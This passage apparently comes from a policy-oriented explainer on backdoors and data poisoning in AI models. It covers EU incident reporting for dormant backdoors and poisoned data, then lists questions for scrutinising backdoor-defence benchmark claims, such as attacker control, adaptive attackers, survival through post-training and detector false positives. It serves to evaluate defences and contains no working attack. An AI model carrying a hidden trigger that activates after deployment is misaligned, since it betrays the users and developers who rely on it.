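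Policymakers could also help supply the missing evidence. The EU code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents apply to harms such as deaths and major cybersecurity breaches. A developer who found a dormant backdoor might therefore have no incident to report, though a near miss can require an update to the model's safety report. Reports of poisoned data caught during filtering would be even more useful for estimating attackers' access to training data, because they would include attacks that failed.

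### Questions for anyone presenting a benchmark result

- **What did the attacker control?** Ask whether it was the data, the labels, the training process or the weights, and get the number of poisoned examples as well as the poisoning rate.
- **What counted as success?** For a language model, ask who or what judged the answers. Then ask how often a model without the backdoor did the same thing.
- **What did the defence cost?** A low ASR means little without clean accuracy or another measure of usefulness, and the running time may rule the method out for a large model.
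- **How many times did you train the model, and what happened in the worst run?**
- **Who tried to break the defence?** Find out whether they knew how it worked, how long they spent, and whether they would have gained anything by succeeding.
- **Where else did you try it?** The answer should include the runs that failed or never finished.
- **What training came after the backdoor was planted?** If there was none, ask what evidence there is that it would survive the developer's usual post-training and compression.
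- **How many clean models did the detector examine?** Ask for the false-positive rate and for the share of alarms that would be correct if only one model in 10,000 had a backdoor.
- **How would the trigger reach the deployed model, and what could the model do next?** For an agent, this means seeing its list of permissions.
- **Which words in the headline go beyond the experiment?** "Any", "all" and "safe" are good places to start.
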